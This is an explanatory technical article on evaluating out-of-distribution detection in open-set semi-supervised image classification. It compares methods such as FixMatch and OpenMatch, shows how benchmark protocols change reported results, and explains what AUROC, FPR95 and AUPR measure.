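# Evaluating out-of-distribution detection in open-set semi-supervised learning: AUROC, closed-set accuracy and transfer across splits

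## What open-set semi-supervised learning is and what it measures

Open-set semi-supervised learning (OSSL) trains an image classifier on a small labelled set and an unlabelled set that contains classes absent from the labelled one. A common test case uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four vehicle classes (airplane, car, ship, truck). A researcher keeps the labels of, say, 50 images per animal class and removes all the other labels, including those of every vehicle. The classifier then learns from 300 labelled animal images and tens of thousands of unlabelled images, many of which show vehicles.

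The six animals are the known classes, and an image of one of them is in-distribution (ID), or an inlier. An image of a truck is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. It is also a seen outlier, because the training pool includes unlabeled images of trucks. Photographs of house numbers, which appear only at test time, are unseen outliers.

Researchers usually judge the trained model by its closed-set accuracy and AUROC. Closed-set accuracy is the share of known-class test images that the model classifies correctly. The model also gives each input an OOD score, which ranks how likely it is to be an outlier. AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many papers report it as a percentage.

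Pools like this are common because unlabelled data is easy to collect and nobody checks it. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* that images crawled from the web by keyword usually cover broader categories than the labelled set, and that checking them by hand would take the labour the method is meant to save. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) describe a more extreme case in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, in which someone with a few photographs of each of ten people adds a large pool of strangers' faces that almost certainly includes none of the ten.

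A semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, such as truck images in a pool meant for animals. A covariate shift is a change in how images of the same classes look, such as cartoon cats or greyscale dogs.

### How a truck gets the label "horse"

Most OSSL methods build on pseudo-labelling, in which the model assigns a class to an unlabelled image and then trains on that class as if it were correct. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to a simple procedure.

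1. Take an unlabelled image and make a weak view of it, flipped half the time and shifted by up to 12.5%.
2. Run the classifier on the weak view. If its highest class probability is at least 0.95, keep that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise skip the image for now.
3. Make a strong view of the same image, with heavy random distortions and a patch blanked out.
4. Train the classifier to give the strong view the pseudo-label.

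Write $q_b$ for the predicted probabilities on the weak view of image $u_b$, $\hat q_b$ for the most probable class, $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ for the strong view, $\tau$ for the threshold and $H$ for cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction. The loss on a batch of $n$ unlabelled images is

$$\ell_u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\,H\big(\hat q_b,\;p(y\mid\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

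and the training procedure adds it to the ordinary loss on the labelled images. Few images clear the threshold early in training. More do as the network grows confident, so the pool comes into use gradually. With only four labels per class, FixMatch reached 88.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in a test where every unlabelled image belonged to a labelled class.

Trucks break that assumption. The classifier produces a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each of the $K$ known classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

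$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so all of the truck's probability must go to animals. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, call this a closed-world assumption. The exponential makes this worse by turning a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. If the logit for "horse" is 5 higher than the logit for each of the other five animals, its probability is about 0.97, which is above the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

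Once the truck's "horse" label passes the confidence threshold, FixMatch trains the network to label distorted versions of the truck as horses too, which can reinforce the error. The threshold removes only low-confidence predictions, so it doesn't filter out confident mistakes.

### Three OOD scores

An OOD score only has to rank inputs, and three kinds appear repeatedly in this literature. Below, a higher score always means that an input is more likely to be an outlier, though several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

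**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes the classifier's top probability and reverses it:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=-\max_k p_k(x)$$

The score relies on outliers tending to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified inliers, even when both are high. In the noise experiment, noise got 91% confidence on average, which makes no sense as a probability of being right. The score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

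**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ is usually 1. Ordinary training on labelled images pushes their energy down, so high energy suggests an outlier. The difference from softmax is easy to see with three classes. Logits of (12, 2, 2) and (6, −4, −4) give identical softmax probabilities, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The energies are about −12 and −6. In general, at $T=1$,

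$$\log\max_k p_k(x)=E(x)+\max_k z_k$$

so the softmax score adds the largest logit back in and cancels much of what energy measures. In a real pair from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The average gain in AUROC was smaller than that pair suggests. Over six outlier datasets, average AUROC rose from 90.90% with softmax to 91.88% with energy, and energy did worse than softmax on two of them, textures and house numbers. Energy remains a standard score in 2026. *TriScore* (2026) describes it as stronger than softmax in many large-scale settings, with one weakness: some classes get larger logits whatever the image, and raw energy mixes this classifier bias with evidence about the input.

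**One-vs-all detectors.** Here each known class has its own yes-or-no classifier. In the version Padhy and colleagues studied, the probability for class $k$ is

$$p_k(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

and nothing forces the $K$ probabilities to add up to one. All of them can be low at once, which amounts to "none of the above". The approach has its own failures. In Padhy and colleagues' tests a variant based on distances to class centres had poor AUROC, because misclassified inliers and outliers overlapped at low confidence.

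Training such detectors also takes some care over negative examples. Saito and Saenko (2021), in *OVANet*, explain why with a cat, a dog and a turtle. If the cat detector learns mostly from turtles, it can place its boundary halfway between cats and turtles and accept a great many things that are not cats. It should learn from dogs. Their loss for a labelled image of class $y$ therefore involves two detectors only, the one for the right class and the wrong-class detector that comes closest to accepting the image:

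$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ova}}=-\log p^{\,y}(\text{in}\mid x)-\min_{j\neq y}\log p^{\,j}(\text{out}\mid x)$$

At test time the OOD score is $p^{\hat y}(\text{out}\mid x)$, where $\hat y$ is the class the ordinary classifier ranks highest.

### From a warning to a standard pair of numbers

Oliver and colleagues introduced the animal split to test whether unlabelled data from other classes can harm semi-supervised learning. They trained semi-supervised methods on the six animal classes with 400 labels per class, and drew the unlabelled pool from four classes, varying how many of the four were among the six. With enough mismatch, using the pool could give a higher error than training on the labels alone. They did not re-tune the methods for the mismatched pools, and said that doing so might narrow the gap. They measured only classification error, not outlier detection.

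Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection became part of the task in 2020, when Yu, Ikami and colleagues named the setting in *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (MTCF) and trained a detector together with the classifier. Every labelled image starts with an OOD score of 0 and every unlabelled image with a score of 1, although many unlabelled images are inliers. The network learns to predict these scores, its predictions replace the scores of the unlabelled images, and the cycle repeats. This works because a network with a high learning rate tends not to memorise wrong labels. Otsu's method then automatically chooses a threshold that splits the scores into two groups, and only the low-scoring images are used for semi-supervised training.

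Yu and colleagues reported accuracy as the main result and AUROC in a separate check with 250 labels. The softmax score was close to useless in that check. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, its AUROC was 50.92% against images from TinyImageNet, a set of everyday objects, and 32.41% against random noise, so the classifier was more confident about noise than about its own classes. MTCF scored above 98% on every pairing, partly because it had trained on a pool containing the same kinds of outlier, which the softmax baseline could not use.

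Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, put the pieces together. OpenMatch has one shared feature extractor, which feeds both an ordinary six-way classifier and six one-vs-all detectors. For the first ten epochs (passes of training) it uses no pseudo-labels at all. The labelled images train the classifier and the detectors. The unlabelled images train only the detectors, through two losses: one pushes each detector towards a definite "in" or "out", and the other penalises any difference between its outputs on two random crops of the same image,

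$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{oc}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in\{\text{in},\text{out}\}}\big|p^{\,j}(t\mid\mathcal{T}_1(u_b))-p^{\,j}(t\mid\mathcal{T}_2(u_b))\big|^2$$

where $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$ are the crops. This consistency loss never has to decide what the image shows, so it cannot teach the network that a truck is a horse. It also does much of the work. With 400 labels per class and the FixMatch step switched off, it raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 75.8% to 96.8%.

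After the tenth epoch, OpenMatch re-sorts the unlabeled pool every epoch. The classifier picks the most likely animal for each image, and that animal's detector gives the probability that the image is "in". If the probability is below 0.5, the image counts as an outlier and is left out of the FixMatch step. Otherwise it goes to FixMatch, which applies its own confidence threshold. A truck can therefore become a training example for "horse" only if both the classifier and the horse detector mistake it for a horse. The 0.5 cut-off is used in training and in the final decision on a test image, but AUROC is calculated only from the ranking of the test images.

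Saito and colleagues reported classification error and AUROC for the same models in the same settings, and later work took up the habit. Their CIFAR-10 results with 100 labels per animal, averaged over three runs and with error converted to accuracy, look like this:

| Method | Closed-set accuracy (%) | AUROC, seen outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 69.5 | 64.7 |
| FixMatch | 70.2 | 60.4 |
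| MTCF | 86.3 | 98.2 |
| OpenMatch | 92.9 | 99.7 |

FixMatch is very slightly more accurate than the model trained without unlabelled data, but its AUROC shows that it is worse at telling animals from vehicles. Saito and colleagues attached their own one-vs-all detector to both models instead of using a softmax score. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means that the 60.4% does not describe FixMatch as originally released.

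The ranking of methods varies between studies. In *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) divide the field into methods that filter suspected outliers, as OpenMatch does, and methods that use the whole pool. On CIFAR-10 with six known classes and only five labels per class, they measured a closed-set accuracy of 83.65% for FixMatch and 47.26% for OpenMatch, the reverse of the 2021 order. They used far fewer labels and different code, so the earlier result may well hold in its own setting. Chen and colleagues also don't report AUROC. They treat all the unknown classes as one extra class and report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight regardless of size.

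Newer methods change other parts of the design. *CaliMatch* (2025) adjusts the confidence of both the classifier and the detector to reduce the number of high-confidence wrong pseudo-labels. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) points out that methods from OpenMatch to CaliMatch assume classes of roughly equal size and do poorly when the unlabelled pool is imbalanced. In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026), the model has to place each outlier at the right branch of a tree of classes as well as detect it, so it might label an unfamiliar animal "mammal".

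### Why both numbers matter in use

Suppose someone runs the animal classifier on 1,000 new photographs, 800 of animals and 200 of vehicles. At 92.9% closed-set accuracy, it labels about 743 of the animals correctly. Without a detector, it also labels all 200 vehicles as animals, but closed-set accuracy doesn't count these errors because its test set contains no vehicles. AUROC doesn't measure how well the model tells the animal classes apart, so a model could rank every vehicle above every animal by outlier score and still confuse cats with dogs half the time.

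Hendrycks and Gimpel worried that classifiers fail without warning. Their example is a medical diagnosis model that classifies difficult cases with high confidence when it should pass them to a person. In such a system, accuracy helps show how far to trust the model's answers on familiar cases. The quality of the OOD score determines how many unfamiliar cases reach the doctor and how many ordinary ones the doctor also has to review.

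## How the benchmarks are built and which choices change the result

Researchers build a benchmark for open-set semi-supervised learning by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels. They can make different choices at each step from there to the final score, so two papers that both report "OpenMatch on CIFAR-10" can describe quite different experiments.

### The split, the label budget and the pool

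Saito and colleagues tested OpenMatch on the animals-and-vehicles split of CIFAR-10 and on three other splits. Two of these use CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses, such as trees or fish. One has 80 known classes and 20 outlier classes, and the other has 55 and 45. In both, no known class shares a superclass with an outlier class. The third split uses ImageNet-30, which has larger photographs in 30 classes, and treats the first 20 classes in alphabetical order as known.

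*CaliMatch* splits CIFAR-100 by class number, with classes 0 to 49 known. The usual numbering is alphabetical, so maple trees are a known class and oak trees are outliers. Outliers are probably harder to detect in this split than in a split by superclass, even though about half the classes are known in both.

*Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision* (Wallin et al., 2023) mostly takes its known classes and its outliers from separate datasets. To test their method, SeFOSS, Wallin and colleagues treat all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and use CIFAR-100, the house numbers of SVHN, or uniform random noise as outliers. They also run tests with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 among the outliers. The two CIFAR sets are hard to tell apart because they come from the same source and contain similar things, such as dogs in one and wolves in the other. With 100 labels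 per class, OpenMatch had an AUROC of 99.7% against vehicles in its original test and 93% against CIFAR-100 in this one. Its closed-set accuracy hardly differed, at 92.9% and 92.2%. Since Wallin and colleagues ran the original OpenMatch code with its original settings, the choice of outliers probably accounts for most of the gap in AUROC.

*ProSub* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, added Tiny ImageNet, with 100 known and 100 outlier classes, and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 known and 50 outlier classes.

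The label budget varies even more than the split, from 5 to 400 labels per class, and a small budget hurts some methods more than others. In the 2026 experiments of Chen and colleagues, FixMatch was far ahead of OpenMatch with 5 labels per animal class, and with 25 it reached 93.47% while OpenMatch reached only 64.73%. According to *Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a detector like OpenMatch's has not learnt to recognise the known classes from so few labels, so it rejects most of the pool, including the animals, and leaves the FixMatch step with little to train on.

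Their own figures fit this account. They measure detection by balanced accuracy, as Chen and colleagues do, with outliers as the extra class:

$$\text{BA}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\text{Recall}_k$$

Recall is the share of a class's images that the model assigns to that class. With six known classes, a model that classifies every image as an outlier has a recall of 1 on the extra class and 0 on the other six, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the seven recalls, is 1/7, or 14.3%. OpenMatch scored 14.1% with 5 labels per class and 14.5% with 10. Its closed-set accuracy in the same experiments was higher, at 47.3% and 53.7%, because that measure doesn't count whether the detector classifies an image as an outlier.

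The benchmarks also differ in how they fill the unlabelled pool. Kong and colleagues use every remaining training image, so about 40% of the CIFAR-10 pool is vehicles, which are the outliers. *CaliMatch* sets the share of outliers directly, at 30% or 60%, and lists a pool of 20,000 images for CIFAR-10. FixMatch's accuracy fell from 88.12% at the lower share to 85.52% at the higher one. The extra vehicles may not explain the whole drop, because a pool of 20,000 holds 14,000 animals at the lower share and 8,000 at the higher, so the model also had fewer useful images.

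Wallin and colleagues separated these two effects over part of the range. They raised the outlier share to one half by adding CIFAR-100 images while keeping all the CIFAR-10 images, then raised it further by removing CIFAR-10 images. FixMatch's closed-set accuracy did not fall significantly while outliers made up less than 40% of the pool. Some of the drop reported in *CaliMatch* may therefore come from the missing animal images, although the two experiments also used different outliers.

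The table sets the main protocols side by side. Label counts are per known class.

| Study | Known / outlier classes | Labels | Model selection | Detection measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues, OpenMatch (2021) | CIFAR-10 6/4; CIFAR-100 80/20 and 55/45; ImageNet-30 20/10 | 50 to 400 | Validation accuracy | AUROC |
| Wallin and colleagues, SeFOSS (2023) | All of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 against another dataset; ImageNet-30 20/10 | 25 to 400 | Median of last five evaluations on CIFAR | AUROC |
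| Wallin and colleagues, ProSub (2024) | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the reverse; ImageNet-30 20/10; ImageNet subset 50/50; Tiny ImageNet 100/100 | 25 to 400 | End of training | AUROC |
| Kong and colleagues (2025) | CIFAR-10 6/4; CIFAR-100 20/80 and 50/50; ImageNet-30 20/10 | 5 to 25; 1% or 5% on ImageNet-30 | Best result over all epochs | Balanced accuracy |
| *CaliMatch* (2025) | SVHN and CIFAR-10 6/4; CIFAR-100 50/50; Tiny ImageNet 100/100; ImageNet 500/500 | 50 to 400 | Validation accuracy | F1 score |
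| Chen and colleagues (2026) | As in Kong and colleagues | 5 to 25; 1% or 5% on ImageNet-30 | Best closed-set validation accuracy | Balanced accuracy |

The studies also differ in network size. Most train a Wide ResNet-28-2, a small image network with about 1.5 million parameters, on both CIFAR sets. For CIFAR-100, Wallin and colleagues use a version four times as wide, so their CIFAR-100 accuracies are not directly comparable with those from the smaller network.

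### One baseline, several results

FixMatch makes a good test of how far protocols matter, because nearly every paper runs it. On the animals-and-vehicles split it has produced these closed-set accuracies:

| Study | Labels per class | Training steps | Unlabelled images per step | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | 100 | 524,288 | 128 | 70.2 |
| Saito and colleagues | 400 | 524,288 | 128 | 83.7 |
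| *CaliMatch*, 30% outliers | 400 | 500,000 | 50 | 88.1 |
| *CaliMatch*, 60% outliers | 400 | 500,000 | 50 | 85.5 |
| Kong and colleagues | 25 | 262,144 | 448 | 92.4 |

Chen and colleagues got 93.47% with 25 labels, close to the figure in the last row. So FixMatch scored more than 20 points higher in the recent papers than in 2021, with a quarter of the labels.

Wallin and colleagues noticed that the early baselines were weak and suggested that the earlier papers had departed from FixMatch's original settings, for example by training for fewer steps. In the OpenMatch paper, Saito and colleagues did shorten the training, and they also cut the number of unlabelled images per labelled image to two, to save computing time. They trained FixMatch with the same reduced settings as OpenMatch, which they considered the fair comparison.

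The number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues ran half as many steps as the OpenMatch paper and still got the much higher figure. They used seven unlabelled images for every labelled one, so their model processed about 117 million unlabelled images, counting repeats, against 67 million in the OpenMatch paper. But the *CaliMatch* runs processed only 25 million and also beat the 2021 result at the same 400 labels. Those runs used a different optimiser (Adam) and a different pool. Saito and colleagues had also attached a one-vs-all detector to FixMatch, which may have affected its training. These comparisons change several settings at once, so they can't isolate the cause.

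In its original paper, OpenMatch beat FixMatch by almost 23 points of accuracy with 100 labels per class. When Wallin and colleagues ran FixMatch with its original settings, again with 100 labels per class but with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, FixMatch reached 92.7% accuracy and OpenMatch 92.2%. Most of OpenMatch's original advantage in accuracy was therefore probably due to an undertrained or badly tuned baseline. OpenMatch was still better at detecting outliers, with an AUROC of 93% compared with 66% for FixMatch.

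OpenMatch has become a baseline, and its reported results also vary between papers. With 25 labels per animal class, Kong and colleagues measured 61.8% and Chen and colleagues 64.73%, a small difference given the spread over seeds. On ImageNet-30 with 5% of the labels, however, the two papers report 63.5% and 86.72%, although both used the USB codebase, the same type of network and the same 20/10 split.

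One known difference is that Kong and colleagues kept the settings recommended in the original papers, while Chen and colleagues started from those settings and tuned them on validation data. That could explain why OpenMatch improved, but it does not explain why MTCF fell from 81.6% to 71.62%. MTCF beats OpenMatch by 18 points on this test in the 2025 paper and trails it by 15 in the 2026 paper. FixMatch barely changed, from 87.7% to 88.82%. Evidently, a baseline's results can differ widely between papers that share a codebase, so a gain of a point or two over a number copied from another paper is very weak evidence of improvement here.

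### Validation labels and the choice of checkpoint

Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They usually choose which checkpoint to report and which settings to use by looking at performance on validation data, which consists of labelled images that the model does not train on.

Saito and colleagues set aside 50 validation images per known class on the CIFAR sets. Their smallest CIFAR-10 experiment therefore has 300 validation labels as well as 300 training labels, so "50 labels per class" uses 100. On ImageNet-30 they used 2,600 labels for validation and 2,600 for training. *CaliMatch* reserves 10% of the training dataset for validation. If that means 10% of CIFAR-10's full training set, it comes to 5,000 images, about twice the 2,400 labelled images used for training. *CaliMatch* also uses the validation labels during training, measuring the model's accuracy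 at each confidence level every epoch and softening the training labels to match.

The OpenMatch validation set contains no outliers, so Saito and colleagues tuned every method for accuracy on the known classes. They tuned even the weight of the consistency loss this way, although the main purpose of that loss is outlier detection, and set it to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 and to 1.0 on CIFAR-100. This is sensible in that someone who starts with labels for six animals has no labelled outliers to tune on, and tuning on the test outliers would leak test information. But the rule ignores AUROC, so two settings with equal accuracy count as equally good, however much they differ in detection.

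Chen and colleagues apply the same principle to checkpoints, using the one with the highest closed-set validation accuracy for the open-set score as well. This at least ensures that both scores come from the same model. If they picked the best checkpoint separately for each measure, they could report an accuracy and a detection score that no single model achieved.

Kong and colleagues report the best closed-set result over all training epochs, to avoid penalising methods that converge slowly. If the same test images are used to choose the best epoch and to measure its accuracy, the reported result will be somewhat too high. If a model's true accuracy stayed fixed and each of 256 measurements had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest measurement would exceed the true value by about 0.8 points on average. Successive checkpoints resemble one another,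 so the real bias is likely to be smaller. Reporting the best epoch can also completely hide a crash in accuracy later in training.

### OpenMatch's collapse on CIFAR-100

Wallin and colleagues found such a crash in their CIFAR tests. They trained each method on five different samples of labelled images and took the median of the last five evaluations in each run, without using validation data to stop early. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, OpenMatch often reached a good accuracy and then lost it. In one of the settings with 2,500 labels, it finished at 18.66%, while a model trained on the labelled images alone reached 33.19% and FixMatch reached 69.39%.

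The official OpenMatch code avoids this collapse by keeping the checkpoint that does best on 50 validation images per class. To give OpenMatch a fair test, Wallin and colleagues reran it with this checkpoint selection, which requires 5,000 extra labels on CIFAR-100. They added the same 5,000 labeled images to SeFOSS's training set, because SeFOSS did not collapse and so did not need early stopping.

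| Training labels before the extra 5,000 | Outliers | OpenMatch accuracy / AUROC (%) | SeFOSS accuracy / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | CIFAR-10 | 63.33 / 86 | 76.16 / 83 |
| 2,500 | SVHN | 63.41 / 100 | 71.78 / 100 |
| 2,500 | Noise | 58.97 / 42 | 73.26 / 100 |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10 | 75.89 / 92 | 79.37 / 83 |
| 10,000 | SVHN | 75.56 / 100 | 76.11 / 100 |
| 10,000 | Noise | 75.08 / 24 | 77.53 / 100 |

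Early stopping restored OpenMatch's accuracy but not its detection of noise, where AUROC stayed below chance. With 10,000 labels, OpenMatch's accuracy was almost the same whether the outliers were house numbers or noise, but its AUROC was 100% for house numbers and 24% for noise. A validation set containing only known classes does not reveal that difference.

Wallin and colleagues object that a large validation set defeats the purpose of semi-supervised learning, which is meant for cases where labels are scarce. Their results support this most strongly at the small label budget, where the validation set is twice the size of the training set. Moving it into training raised SeFOSS's accuracy from 68.48% to 76.16% with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. With 10,000 training labels, the gain was less than two points. Counting both training and validation labels, SeFOSS with 7,500 labels was about as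 accurate as OpenMatch with 15,000, but OpenMatch was better at detecting the CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 92% against 83%.

The objection is weaker as an argument against validation data in general. Noticing that a model has fallen from around 60% accuracy to 19% does not take 5,000 images. With $n$ validation images and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

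$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 5 points for $p=0.6$ and $n=100$. A hundred labels would expose the collapse, and the other 4,900 could go into training. The experiment compares two extreme uses of the extra labels and leaves out this middle course, which might have narrowed the gap in accuracy considerably.

SeFOSS and its successor, ProSub, also require a weight on self-supervision, the part of training that needs no class labels. In SeFOSS, the weight is 5 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100. For ProSub, Wallin and colleagues use values from 10 to 50 depending on the dataset and note that the weight benefits from some tuning. Because training is stable, neither method needs labels to decide when to stop, but someone applying either to a new dataset would still want some labels to choose the weight. A fairer benchmark would fix the total number of labels, including those used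 for validation, and let researchers choose how to divide them for each method.

Later tables can mix results from checkpoints chosen in different ways. The ProSub comparison reuses the early-stopped OpenMatch results on CIFAR-100, marked with a dagger, alongside results from methods evaluated at the end of training. On ImageNet-30, its 92.53% for SeFOSS comes from a checkpoint that Wallin and colleagues picked using 1,000 labelled validation images, to match the procedure in the OpenMatch paper, while the 93.37% for ProSub comes from the end of training. This difference in procedure, if anything, favours SeFOSS, the older method.

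### Which outliers and which score enter the result

The last choice is which outliers to test on. Wallin and colleagues use only seen outliers, which come from the same source as those in the pool. Saito and colleagues report seen and unseen outliers separately, while Fan, Kukleva and colleagues, in *SSB*, average the two into one headline AUROC. Averaging can change how large a method's advantage looks. In the OpenMatch paper's CIFAR-10 test with 100 labels per class, OpenMatch leads MTCF by only 1.5 points on seen outliers. Over four unseen datasets, it averages 95.0% against MTCF's 89.2%, so averaging seen and unseen results equally would widen the lead to about 3.7 points.

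The AUROC reported for "FixMatch" also comes from a different detector in each paper. Saito and colleagues added one-vs-all detectors, Wallin and colleagues used the energy score, and Fan and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability.

An AUROC can't be calculated from the balanced accuracy reported by Kong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, or from the F1 score in *CaliMatch*, because both measures depend on the method's threshold between known and unknown classes and AUROC does not. If OpenMatch's detector puts nearly every image on the outlier side of its 0.5 threshold, its balanced accuracy with six known classes will be about 14%, even if it gives every vehicle a higher outlier score than every animal and so has a perfect AUROC.

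## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the test images, so a user can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect, or whether the images that pass the detector get the right class.

### From a threshold to a curve

To turn OOD scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold $t$. The detector flags every input that scores $t$ or higher as an outlier and accepts the rest. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of outliers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of inliers that it flags by mistake:

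$$\text{TPR}(t)=P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})\ge t\big),\qquad \text{FPR}(t)=P\big(s(x_{\text{in}})\ge t\big)$$

Suppose a small test set has three outliers, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four inliers, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these rates:

| Threshold | Outliers flagged | Inliers flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 |
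| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR, and AUROC is the area under it. Here the curve has a height of 2/3 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area is 1/3 + 1/2, or about 0.83.

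Counting pairs gives the same number. Three outliers and four inliers make 12 pairs. The outliers at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all four inliers, and the outlier at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the order is right in 10 pairs out of 12. The two methods agree because each inlier moves the curve to the right by a quarter, at a height equal to the share of outliers that score above that inlier. In general,

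$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})>s(x_{\text{in}})\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})=s(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

where the second term gives half credit for ties.

### AUROC doesn't set a threshold

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. With images of house numbers as the outliers, ODIN had an AUROC of 89.90%, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, it missed 50.92% of the house numbers. A lower threshold, which they set using CIFAR-100 images as outliers, cut the misses to 17.00% but raised false alarms to 19.56%. SNGP had an AUROC of 99.06% and missed 4.95% of the house numbers at 5% false alarms.

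In open-set semi-supervised learning, a user has labelled inliers and can choose a threshold that flags 5% of them. Without labelled outliers, the user can't check how many outliers that threshold will catch. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on inliers or on a separate set of outliers, and keeping it fixed for every outlier dataset in the final test.

Many papers add the false positive rate at 95% TPR, or FPR95:

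$$\text{FPR95}=\text{FPR}(t_{95}),\qquad t_{95}=\max\{t:\text{TPR}(t)\ge 0.95\}$$

Papers define FPR95 differently because they disagree about which class is "positive". If outliers are positive, the threshold in the worked example has to flag all three outliers, and it also flags two of the four inliers, so FPR95 is 50%. If inliers are positive, the detector has to accept all four inliers, and it also accepts one of the three outliers, so FPR95 is 33%. Papers from 2026 still use both definitions. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graph data, counts flagged inliers as false positives, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted outliers.

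The medical imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) treats outliers as positive but measures FPR95 at the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of inliers correctly. With outliers as the positive class, the false positive rate at that threshold would always be 5%, so FPR95 presumably measures the share of outliers accepted as inliers. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the scores reversed.

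FPR95 also doesn't provide a threshold for a deployed system, because it sets its threshold on the test data. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, therefore reports two rates, one at a threshold chosen on the known test signals and one at a threshold fixed beforehand on validation signals. Only the second rate describes how often a deployed system would accept an unknown transmitter.

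AUROC and FPR95 can rank methods differently. In one test in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026), using the largest logit as the score gave the best AUROC. But at a threshold that kept 95% of the known signals, it accepted 90.67% of the unknown ones (its FPR95), compared with 70.89% for OSCAL, the paper's own method. In another test, OSCAL had the best AUROC but not the best FPR95.

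### The share of outliers changes what an alarm means

Suppose a detector catches 95% of outliers and flags 5% of inliers. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers, depends on the share $\pi$ of outliers among all inputs:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

A detector that flags 95% of outliers and 5% of inliers has a precision of 95% when half the inputs are outliers. If only 1% are outliers, then among 10,000 inputs it flags 95 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 inliers, so precision falls to 95 out of 590, or about 16%. AUROC is the same in both cases because TPR is calculated only over outliers and FPR only over inliers.

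The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on the share of outliers. Recall is another name for TPR. With $N_{\text{out}}$ outliers, whose scores are $t_i$, a common way to calculate AUPR is

$$\text{AUPR}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{out}}}\text{Precision}(t_i)$$

In the worked example, precision is 1 at the scores 0.9 and 0.7 and 3/5 at 0.4, so AUPR is 0.87. If the test set had ten copies of each inlier, precision at 0.4 would fall to 3/23 and AUPR to 0.71, while AUROC would stay at 0.83. AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive. With inliers as the positive class, it is 0.89 for the original seven images. *OpenMIBOOD* calculates AUPR both ways and reports the harmonic mean.

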